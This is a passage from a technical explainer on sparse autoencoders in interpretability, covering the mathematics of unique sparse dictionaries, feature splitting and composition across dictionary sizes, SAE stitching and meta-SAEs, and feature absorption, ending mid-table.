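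### Why reconstruction is not enough

Collect the activation vectors as the columns of a matrix X, and their codes, meaning the lists of latent strengths, as the columns of a matrix Z. A perfect reconstruction means that X = DZ, where D is the dictionary. For any invertible matrix R,

X = DZ = (DR)(R⁻¹Z)

so the dictionary DR with the codes R⁻¹Z reconstructs the activations just as well. There are infinitely many choices of R, and only a further assumption can decide between them.

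Sparsity is the usual constraint for choosing among decompositions. For example, the activation vectors (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4) each need only one active element if the dictionary consists of the two axes. If the dictionary is rotated by 45°, each vector needs two, and (3, 0) becomes 2.12 times one direction minus 2.12 times the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses this kind of example to explain why a sparsity penalty removes much of the freedom to rotate the dictionary.

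But the choice depends on the data. If the vectors were (3, 2) and (1, 4), both dictionaries would need two active elements for each vector, so counting active elements would not favour either dictionary.

There are two questions about uniqueness. The first is whether each activation vector has only one sparse code for a given dictionary. The second is whether only one dictionary gives sparse codes for all the data. Answering yes to one question doesn't settle the other.

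### One code for a fixed dictionary

When a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, every vector has infinitely many codes, but perhaps only one of them is sparse. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, answer this with the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If

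spark(D) > 2k

then no vector has two different codes with *k* or fewer active elements. To see why, suppose a vector had two such codes. Their difference would have at most 2*k* nonzero entries and would reconstruct the zero vector, so 2*k* or fewer directions would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

Four directions in three dimensions show where the limit lies:

**p** = (1, 0, 1), **q** = (−1, 0, 1), **r** = (0, 1, 1), **s** = (0, −1, 1)

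Any three of the vectors **p**, **q**, **r** and **s** are linearly independent, but all four are dependent because **p** + **q** = **r** + **s** = (0, 0, 2), so the spark is 4. Codes with one active element are unique because 4 is greater than 2 × 1. With two active elements the condition fails, because 4 is not greater than 2 × 2, and (0, 0, 2) has two codes, **p** + **q** and **r** + **s**, which share no active element.

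Finding the spark of a large dictionary means searching through combinations of directions, which quickly becomes impossible. The coherence μ is much easier to compute. It is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. Codes with *k* active elements are unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the example, **p** and **r** have a cosine of 0.5, so the right-hand side is 1.5. The condition therefore guarantees uniqueness for one active element but not for two.

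For dictionaries of the size used in interpretability, the two conditions set very different limits on the number of active elements. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769 with probability 1, so codes with up to 384 active elements are unique. But 32,768 directions in that space have a coherence of at least 0.036 by the Welch bound, so the coherence condition can guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active elements. If the directions are random, their coherence is a little over 0.2 and the limit falls to two. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues averaged between 35 and 44 active latents per input, too many for the coherence condition to guarantee a unique code.

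The spark condition allows so many active elements because it assumes that the reconstruction is exact. Three directions in a plane can be 1° apart and still have a spark of 3, which makes one-element codes unique. Yet an error of less than 1% of the vector's length is enough to confuse one direction with its neighbour. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) point out in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that sparse codes are in general unstable when the data contain noise, but prove that recovery is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

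### One dictionary for the data

Now suppose the dictionary is unknown. Three features have independent directions in three dimensions, and at most two are present at a time. Every vector then has exactly one code in the true dictionary. But if the first two features always occur together, the activations that contain them lie in a plane, and other pairs of directions in that plane reconstruct them just as sparsely. Zhao makes the same point about SAEs, noting that without additional assumptions, reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

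More varied data remove the ambiguity. If the first feature sometimes occurs with the third instead, those activations lie in a second plane. The two planes meet in a line along the first feature's direction.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose each example has exactly *k* active elements out of *d*, and every combination of *k* elements occurs in at least *k* + 1 examples. To rule out coincidences, examples with the same combination must also span all *k* of its dimensions, and *k* + 1 examples with different combinations must be linearly independent. Then the dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its elements, provided its spark exceeds 2*k*. The theorem also requires any rival dictionary and its codes to meet these conditions.

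Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the restrictions on the rival. If the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the data are varied enough, then every other decomposition with *k* active elements and a dictionary of the same size is the true one, reordered and rescaled. They construct a set of

k · C(d, k)²

examples that is varied enough for every such dictionary, where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* elements out of *d*. For a particular dictionary, *k* + 1 random examples of each combination are enough with probability 1. The proof extends the argument about planes: examples that share a combination determine a subspace, and the intersections of these subspaces narrow down to single directions.

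For 16 elements with 3 active, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 random examples are enough. For 4,096 elements with 40 active, a modest size for an SAE, the same calculation gives about 10⁹⁸ examples. No training set will ever be that large. But that many examples are sufficient, not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning has succeeded in experiments with less data.

A second limit, which matters more for interpretability, is that the theorem compares only dictionaries of the same size with the same *k*. It doesn't rule out replacing the six-latent dictionary for three colours and three shapes with the nine-latent one, which needs only one latent at a time. Even a perfect uniqueness result of this kind would leave the choice of dictionary size open.

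### Recent theorems for SAEs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the Hillar–Sommer theorem to TopK SAEs. They give three conditions under which two SAEs trained on the same data must have the same dictionary:

- each code has exactly *k* active latents, which TopK ensures;
- the reconstruction error is close to zero on data that include the varied examples the theorem needs;
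- the encoder approximately recovers any *k*-sparse code from the vector that the decoder builds from it.

They prove that an exact version of the third condition implies the spark condition. When they summarize the result, they list sparsity, low reconstruction error and the spark condition but leave out the varied data, which the theorem also requires.

With a typical encoder, the third condition never holds exactly for a dictionary with more latents than dimensions. Such an encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and keeps the *k* largest results. It can exactly recover every code with one or two active latents only if each row of the matrix has a dot product of 1 with its own latent's direction and 0 with every other latent's direction. The number of latents that meet this requirement cannot exceed the number of dimensions. An approximate version of the condition might hold, but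 the algebraic proof does not cover it. Song and colleagues treat agreement between SAEs on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not as something their theorem guarantees.

The theory describes small artificial cases well. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 examples, far more than the 2,240 needed, from 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active at a time. TopK SAEs with 16 latents recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. SAEs with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63 on the same data. Their average had been 0.72 earlier in training, so minimising the loss further seems to have moved them away from the true features.

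Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, treat the two questions about uniqueness as one. They train SAEs whose latents have a fixed order, and their theorem states that the best such SAE recovers the true dictionary if that dictionary meets the spark condition. The theorem is false as stated because it does not require varied data, and a single activation vector cannot determine a whole dictionary. Adding that requirement would repair the theorem.

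The same paper gives μ(*k* − 1) < 1 as a coherence condition for unique codes, but the standard condition is equivalent to μ(2*k* − 1) < 1. The paper's weaker condition is not enough to guarantee unique codes. The directions **p**, **q**, **r** and **s** satisfy it with μ = 0.5 and *k* = 2, but (0, 0, 2) has two codes.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same latents activate on the same inputs. For some dictionaries, any SAE has an equally accurate alternative with the same dictionary but a different encoder, which activates different latents on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore produce SAEs with the same directions but different active latents on a given text.

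Their second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique. It uses the restricted isometry property,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

which requires the reconstruction D*z* to have nearly the same length as the code *z*. If this holds for the difference between two codes, then clearly different codes give clearly different reconstructions, so a small error cannot swap one for the other. The classical version covers every possible combination of latents. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that arise by pooling the active latents of two actual inputs, which makes it possible to estimate from data and to encourage during training.

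The theorem also assumes that both SAEs have a small reconstruction error on almost all activations. For each latent, there must be two inputs that share that latent and no other, and the strengths of the latents must vary enough within each combination. Two SAEs that meet these conditions have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, and the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one does not need every combination of latents to occur, so it is the closest to how people train SAEs.

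### Assumptions that trained SAEs break

Reconstruction error is the most obvious departure. Nelson and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on activations from Pythia 160M. On activations scaled to length 1, its average squared error was 0.166, which corresponds to an error vector about 0.4 long. A theorem about errors that approach zero gives little information about an error this large. Some of the error may come from structure that no sparse sum of fixed directions can capture, such as concepts that lie along a curve.

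Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose an SAE has one latent for animals and another for dogs, and the dog latent is active only when the animal latent is. Any two inputs that share the dog latent then also share the animal latent, which violates the requirement that latents occur in varied combinations.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that such a pair cannot survive in an optimal dictionary at all. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty, non-negative strengths and an ideal encoder that always finds the best code, but it makes no assumption about how the data arose. It gives conditions that any local optimum must satisfy, meaning any solution that small changes cannot improve. For two latents, if the second is sometimes inactive, the condition is that −cos θ lies within the range of

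(z₂ − z̄₂) / z̄₂

over the inputs on which the first latent is inactive. Here θ is the angle between the latents' directions, *z*₂ is the strength of the second latent and *z̄*₂ is its average strength.

If the first latent is "animal" and the second is "dog", then *z*₂ is always 0 when the first is inactive. The expression always equals −1, so cos θ has to be 1 and the two latents must have the same direction. Even if a network represents the two features along different directions, the optimal dictionary won't contain this pair of latents. So an SAE can give the wrong list of features even when it has one best solution and training always finds it. Independent sparse features, by contrast, satisfy the condition at any angle.

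Most SAEs also restrict strengths to non-negative values, while the classical theorems allow negative ones. If the network uses both positive and negative strengths along a direction, the SAE needs two latents that point in opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. A dictionary with two exactly opposite directions has a coherence of 1 and a spark of 2, so neither condition guarantees uniqueness, even when only one latent is active.

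This means that the guarantees don't apply, but the codes may still be unique. If a code activates both members of an opposed pair, they partly cancel, so a code with only one of them can produce the same result with fewer latents. Requiring nonnegative strengths can even make codes unique when the spark condition fails. For example, with three directions 120° apart in a plane, the sum of the first two is also −1 times the third. Without negative strengths, the sum of the first two is the only code for that vector with at most two active elements.

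In that example, the simple encoder's ReLU readout recovers the first two features at only half strength, even though the right code exists and is unique.

Nelson and colleagues measured how much this matters on artificial data with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. They trained SAEs that allow negative strengths with several seeds, then matched the latents between each pair of SAEs. On a typical input, the latents active in both SAEs made up 49% of those active in either. They then kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds each code one latent at a time. The overlap rose to 91%, so most of the disagreement had come from the encoders.

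### Tied optima and missed optima

Two training runs can give different dictionaries for two broad reasons. Several dictionaries may tie for the lowest loss, in which case better training won't help, and choosing between them requires a further assumption or a different loss. Alternatively, one dictionary may have a lower loss than all the others, but runs with different seeds stop at different points before reaching it. A better training method could then lead them to the same dictionary.

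The training losses help tell these apart. If one SAE has a much lower loss than another of the same type, the second has missed a better solution. Equal losses are harder to interpret, because both runs can miss the best solution by the same amount.

Song and colleagues gave SAEs more latents than there were features, which apparently made several different solutions about equally good. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the average cosine between the true features and their best-matching latents was 0.95, but the average between latents from two runs was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to several latents representing the same feature about equally well, with different runs learning different versions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the first average covers the best 80 matches and the second covers all 160 latents.

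Wang and colleagues give a clear example of SAE training missing a better solution. Their artificial data had 100 features in 80 dimensions, with 5 active at a time. Ordinary TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with the true dictionary and a reconstruction error of 0.0257. SAEs with ordered latents had a similarity of 0.81 and an error of 0.0073. Ordering the latents doesn't let an SAE compute anything that an ordinary one couldn't, so the much better solution was available to the ordinary SAEs too. The advantage did not appear in a second test, based on Song and colleagues' artificial data, where the ordered SAEs had a higher error than the alternatives and about the same consistency.

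Better encoders can also make separate runs learn more similar dictionaries when a good sparse solution is known to exist. Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder's single matrix multiplication with five rounds of correction and encouraged the restricted isometry property during training. On the artificial data, the error fell almost to zero, and the average cosine between dictionaries from different seeds was 0.999. Training took about 82 million examples, far fewer than the 10⁹⁸ in the classical theorem. Part of the improvement over ordinary TopK SAEs came from the choice of test data, which contained negative strengths that an ordinary SAE can represent only with opposed pairs.

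On Pythia's activations, the same change of encoder had the opposite effect on agreement. The average cosine between dictionaries fell from 0.858 to 0.797, even though the error fell from 0.179 to 0.148. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, which would make this a case of missed optima, but tied optima would explain the result at least as well. A more flexible encoder may give the SAE more ways to reach the same error, and nobody knows whether Pythia's activations have an exact sparse decomposition.

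Existing theory does not settle whether training finds the right dictionary, because most of it concerns what happens near a solution. Schnass, in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, studies when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the criterion behind K-SVD, a widely used dictionary learning algorithm. When it is, a run that starts close enough can settle there, but a run from a random start may end up elsewhere. Hillar and Sommer also leave open whether any training method finds the dictionary their theorem shows to be unique. Dorrell finds that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for a local optimum on the data they were trained on. This suggests that training usually reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best one.

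Dorrell does identify one case in which missed optima are not a problem. For *N* activation vectors and a dictionary of at least *N*(*N* + 1)/2 latents, the ideal problem has an equivalent convex form, in which every local optimum is also a global one. For just 1,000 activation vectors, that means 500,500 latents. With a dictionary this large, the optimal solution also gives each distinct direction in the data its own latent, so the decomposition explains little.

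## Feature splitting as the dictionary grows

The uniqueness theorems do not determine how many latents an SAE should have. Researchers often train SAEs of several sizes on the same activations. A larger SAE contains new latents as well as altered versions of many latents in the smaller one.

Feature splitting occurs when one broad latent is replaced by several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. For example, a latent for mathematics in a small SAE may split into separate latents for geometry and topology in a larger one. The larger SAE may also learn a feature that the smaller one lacked, or merge two independent features into one latent, which is called composition.

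| Change | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Base64 text | Letters in base64; digits in base64; base64 that encodes ordinary text |
| Discovery | Nothing similar | The phrase "make sure" |
| Composition | Blue; square | Blue square |

Discovery shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, and composition shows that the larger one is not atomic. Splitting is harder to interpret, because the narrower latents may reflect distinctions the network makes or may just be the broad latent combined with something else. A separate problem, called feature absorption, occurs when a broad latent remains in the larger dictionary but stops activating on inputs that a narrower latent covers.

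### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in their 2023 work on a one-layer transformer. Their best-known example involves base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, active on every token of such strings. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three that together covered the same text, and an SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

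Of the three latents, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings. The examples that activated it most strongly contained ordinary text encoded in base64, unlike those for the other two, a distinction the researchers had not been looking for.

"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features". On this view, the network stores clusters of similar features in nearly the same direction, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with a single, less specific latent. A small dictionary would then summarise a large one, and choosing the right size would matter less.

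In 2024, Anthropic trained much larger SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest, which look like newly discovered features rather than splits of existing ones.

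Chemical elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had their own latents, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Across several kinds of concept, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents in use. By that rule, isolating a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take on the order of a billion latents. Even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

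### Why sparsity favours "blue square"

The training loss can produce composition, as the example of colours and shapes from the definition of atomicity shows. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular unit vectors. It represents a blue square as **b** + **s**, with both features at strength 1.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents for a blue square | Blue, square | Blue square |
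| Their directions | **b**, **s** | (**b** + **s**)/√2 |
| Their strengths | 1, 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 cost | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the nine-latent one has an L1 penalty about 29% lower. Adding a "blue square" latent therefore lowers the loss, even though the network stores colour and shape separately. The directions have length 1 because SAEs with an L1 penalty usually require this. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty simply by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

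Training a TopK SAE creates a similar incentive, because describing a blue square with one active latent instead of two leaves another of the *k* latents free to reduce the remaining error.

The combined latent's advantage depends on the angle between the features' directions and on their relative strengths. If the directions of blue and square are 60° apart instead of perpendicular, the combined latent's penalty rises to 1.73. If blue has strength 2 and square has strength 1, the combined latent leaves a squared error of at least 0.5, because it can only produce equal amounts of each.

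Giving each combination its own latent takes up space in the dictionary. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes need 200 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 10,000 if every pair does. Small dictionaries therefore tend to have latents for individual colours and shapes, while large ones have room for the common combinations.

Dorrell credits Till (2024) with the argument that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves. This raises the question of whether SAEs find "true features" at all, even with the right number of latents.

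Suppose there are three perpendicular features of strength 1 and three latents. The first two features often occur together, and the third is rare. We could use the third latent for the rare feature or for the combination of the other two. With a sparsity weight λ of 0.1 and an ideal encoder, a combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs, while leaving out the third feature raises the loss by about 0.90 each time it occurs. Using the latent for the combination therefore gives a lower total loss if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as the third feature. Frequency differences this large are common in language.

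Small artificial experiments seemed to confirm that SAEs learn combinations, but one of them had a flaw. Each input combined one feature from a mutually exclusive pair with one from a second such pair, at equal strength. We can draw the four possible combinations as the corners of a square centred on zero. The SAE learned the diagonals, and the experimenters counted these as composed features because they had defined the true features along the sides.

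But four latents along the diagonals describe this data with one latent active at a time, while four along the sides need two. Nothing in the data is a reason to prefer the sides, and one of the experimenters later accepted this objection. The objection is weaker for the example with three colours and three shapes, because the parts need only six latents and the combinations need nine. Shi and colleagues make the related point that a dictionary can describe the trained network correctly even when it disagrees with the list of features that generated the data.

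### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs, a method they call SAE stitching, to separate the discovery of new features from changes to existing latents in real language models. They used their eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B.

First they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the stitched SAE probably contained the same information twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified each latent by its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. Latents below 0.7 are novel latents, and the rest are reconstruction latents.

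The SAE with 1,536 latents, for example, has a novel latent for the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the 768-latent SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the phrase appears, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59 and the larger SAE's by 0.29.

Bussmann and Leask (2024) give the full counts for this pair of SAEs in an earlier account of the work, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*.

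| Latents added to the 768-latent SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 657 novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| 879 reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

The threshold of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary, correctly predicts whether adding a latent raises or lowers the smaller SAE's error for 80% of the latents. It is much more reliable for novel latents than for reconstruction latents, about a third of which also lowered the error. Adding all 657 novel latents together cut the error by almost 10%, which is roughly half the difference between the two SAEs.

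In the second step, Leask and colleagues swapped reconstruction latents with the latents they resembled in the smaller SAE. These swaps nearly always reduced the number of active latents. Their effect on the error is less clear, since Leask and colleagues say in one place that swaps improve reconstruction on average and in another that swaps generally make it worse. By alternating additions and swaps, they moved through a series of SAEs from 768 to 12,288 latents. They lowered the threshold to 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and the same procedure worked.

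Stitching is evidence against completeness because it showed that the smaller SAEs were missing information that the larger ones had. Differences between training runs cannot easily explain the gap. Between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match above the same threshold, but between sizes 768 and 1,536, only 57% of the larger SAE's latents did. This doesn't prove that every larger dictionary would also be incomplete. Stitching also measures only how well activations are reconstructed, so a novel latent could improve the score without representing anything that later layers use.

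Some reconstruction latents closely resembled more than one latent in the smaller SAE, as composition predicts, whereas simple splitting would give each narrow latent a single parent. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that their latents did not form a tree, because they could merge as well as split when the dictionary grew.

The threshold makes such merging hard to count. A latent that combines two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.707 with each, just enough for a match. One that combines three has a cosine of 0.577 with each, so the method would class it as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three features.

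### Breaking latents into smaller pieces

If large SAEs contain latents that are combinations, it should be possible to take those latents apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first SAE instead of on activations from text. They rebuilt the directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction.

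The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones and operating systems, but also for Californian cities.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. By comparison, in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would typically explain less than a tenth of the variance in another random direction. So the latents of the large SAE share a great deal of structure, although almost half of the variance remains unexplained.

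The researchers then tested whether the decompositions made sense by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, which would seldom be related to the right one. The descriptions of the meta-latents were also based partly on the latents they help to rebuild, which could include the correct answer.

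The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with their closest matches from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. So latents in the large SAE are often close to sums of latents that a small SAE learns directly from the activations.

In an informal experiment on GPT-2, researchers removed some meta-latents from the latent for Tokyo and added one from the latent for Paris. The model then favoured French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but its answers for Tokyo's country and continent did not change. This suggests that some meta-latents have separate effects. However, many other combinations of attributes would not change separately, and a meta-latent for words ending in "-us" could make the model place Tokyo in France, which is hard to explain.

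These results are evidence against atomicity, since a latent that divides into meaningful pieces is not a smallest unit. They don't show that the pieces are smallest units either, because the division is only approximate and a meta-SAE of a different size might divide the latents differently. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods find neither canonical units nor the right dictionary size, and that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

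### Splitting that follows a real hierarchy

The best reply to these results is that narrow latents may reflect distinctions the network makes. Bricken and colleagues found that finer latents were associated with different predictions as well as different inputs. Their broad latent for "the" in mathematical text made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A narrower latent for machine learning favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra favoured "quotient" and "subgroup". Among the base64 latents, the one for digits gave much less support to a digit coming next. This is useful for prediction because the tokenizer usually joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit is unlikely after a single-digit token.

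Latents that predict different tokens could still be combinations of simpler parts. A latent that merged "the" with "the topic is machine learning" would also favour "dataset". In a one-layer model, a latent's direct effect on the next-token scores is linear, so the effect of a merged direction is the sum of the effects of its parts. The evidence shows that the finer distinctions matter to the network's output, but not that each one is a separate unit.

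A coarse and a fine description can also both be correct. A photograph of a labrador is a photograph of a dog, and a network may represent both facts. A meta-SAE that splits the labrador direction into a general dog direction and a remainder may have found this hierarchy. If so, the split would not be evidence against labrador being a feature of the network.

Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary help explain why a large SAE would lose a broad latent. An optimal dictionary cannot contain both a labrador latent and a dog latent that is active on every labrador, so a large dictionary can replace the dog latent with a latent for each breed. The breed latents can remain together because no two are active on the same input. If a broad latent disappears in a larger SAE, that is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the corresponding feature.

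A reader of Bussmann and Leask's post proposed a way to distinguish two kinds of splitting. If one latent splits into three that are rarely active together, the three could be varieties of one concept, like breeds of dog. If they are often active together in varying proportions, they may instead be coordinates for a shared region of the space. The days of the week would be a good test case, since some models appear to arrange them in a circle, and an SAE might use several latents to cover such a curved concept.

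Some latents may not split at all. Peng and colleagues found that most latents in a small dictionary had a match in every larger one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that growing a dictionary replaces nearly all of its latents. The share could be different in models that generate text.

### Whether splitting ever stops

Dorrell found that a large enough dictionary, if optimal under the L1 loss, has a latent for each direction in the data. This is because whenever two latents with different directions are active on one activation vector, a single latent pointing at that vector gives the same reconstruction with a smaller L1 penalty. Directions are measured from the SAE's constant vector, so vectors on the same ray from that point can share a latent. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues' conjecture implies that growing the dictionary should eventually lead to a fixed list of true features.

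Splitting can stop early if the data have few such rays. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm. The sparsity penalty also limits splitting. Once every activation vector's reconstruction error is small enough compared with the penalty, no further latent can reduce the loss. A stronger penalty makes this happen sooner.

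*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives experimental support for such a limit. It compares counting features to measuring a coastline, whose length keeps growing as the ruler gets shorter. The study applied SAEs with half to 16 times as many latents as neurons to small networks, which had 64 hidden neurons and had learned three simple tasks with four input bits each. When the weight on the L1 penalty was at least 0.1, the number of features eventually stopped growing as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it grew throughout the range, and at 10 almost no features remained.

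The paper treats the plateau as a measure of the network's structure. That is plausible for these tasks, because the researchers knew roughly how many meaningful features there could be. Nobody knows this number for a language model, and a plateau that depends on the penalty could reflect the choice of penalty as much as the network.

A lower loss does not show that a dictionary has better features. Shi and colleagues describe a distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two, though the random directions are clearly not a better list of features. Losses can be compared fairly only between dictionaries of the same size, or with an added penalty for each latent.

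### Training for more atomic latents

Recent work has tried to make latents more atomic during training. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together. The method adds the following penalty for each latent to the SAE's loss:

exp(−‖**w** − **ŵ**‖² / σ²)

Here **w** is the latent's decoder direction, **ŵ** is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² sets how close the two must be for the penalty to matter. The penalty is near 1 when a few meta-latents can rebuild the direction and near 0 when they cannot. Training alternates between the two networks, so the SAE keeps moving its latents away from directions that the meta-SAE has learned to rebuild.

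On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents, the method reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5%. An automatic test measured how well the latents fit their written descriptions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.248, compared with 0.230 for an ordinary SAE. This improvement was small, and only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. With a stronger penalty, the latents' activity became more correlated than in the ordinary SAE, so pushing directions apart does not reliably separate features.

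The examples show that whether the new SAE's latents are more atomic depends on what we mean by atomic. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". It also replaced one latent for "let" with three for different uses of the word. So a method meant to make latents less divisible produced more splitting. This is reasonable if the original latents mixed unrelated meanings, but it does not undo compositions such as Einstein. Levinson says that a latent for Einstein may be worth a place in the dictionary anyway.

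Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a unit as atomic if, in an explanation, we assign a cause or effect to it directly without dividing it further. Ideally, latents and concepts would match one to one. With fewer latents than concepts, the SAE must leave some concepts out or combine several in one latent. With more latents than concepts, some latents go unused or represent the same concept as another latent.

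This account allows both coarse and fine units, but it does not determine how many there should be. Someone still has to decide which set of concepts an explanation needs. Under this definition, atomicity alone cannot reveal the network's own units, because a part can be atomic in one explanation and divisible in another.

Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the activations were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Sparser SAEs tended to concentrate more of their activity in a few latents. Zhang and Wang therefore ask whether stronger sparsity separates features into finer units or mainly suppresses the weaker latents.

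### Choosing a size in practice

Because no single dictionary size is correct, Leask and colleagues recommend trying several and choosing the one that best suits the task. No size did best in all of their tests. In one test, they tried to predict properties of a text, such as its language or whether a product review was positive, from a single latent. The effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied across eight datasets. In another, they deleted latents to remove one concept while leaving others intact. Larger dictionaries generally did worse at this, though not every increase in size made the results worse.

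*Med-SegLens* (2026) follows a similar approach for a model that marks regions in medical images. The researchers compared dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. The smallest dictionary produced broad latents, while the largest dictionary split features and left many more latents permanently inactive. They chose 16 as the best compromise between reconstruction, latents in use and interpretability, though this choice depends on how much weight each is given.

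Splitting can also distort comparisons between models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tests latents one at a time for a role in directing attention. If a large dictionary spreads one concept over several latents, each has only part of the effect and may fall below the test's threshold. According to the paper, this may be one reason fewer latents passed in Llama 3.1 8B (32,768 latents in its SAE) than in Gemma 2 9B (16,384). Testing related latents in groups would reduce the problem, but researchers would first have to decide which latents belong together.

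## Feature absorption

Feature absorption damages a broad latent without replacing it: a more specific latent takes over its work on some inputs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*, after studying Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. One of these SAEs, with about 16,000 latents, has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" correctly. A latent for that particular word is active instead.

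The direction of the "short" latent contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's does. But the "short" latent was about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting the "short" latent to zero weakened the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. Setting it to zero had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

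Splitting is easier to notice than absorption. Another Gemma Scope SAE has one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and a person can describe both correctly. After absorption, the examples that activate the general latent still all fit the description "starts with S", so a person reading them can't tell that the latent doesn't activate on "short".

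### Why the loss favours the exception

Suppose the network represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). Any other word starting with S gives the activation (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent: encoder weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| General latent: direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
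| "Short" latent: encoder weights | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
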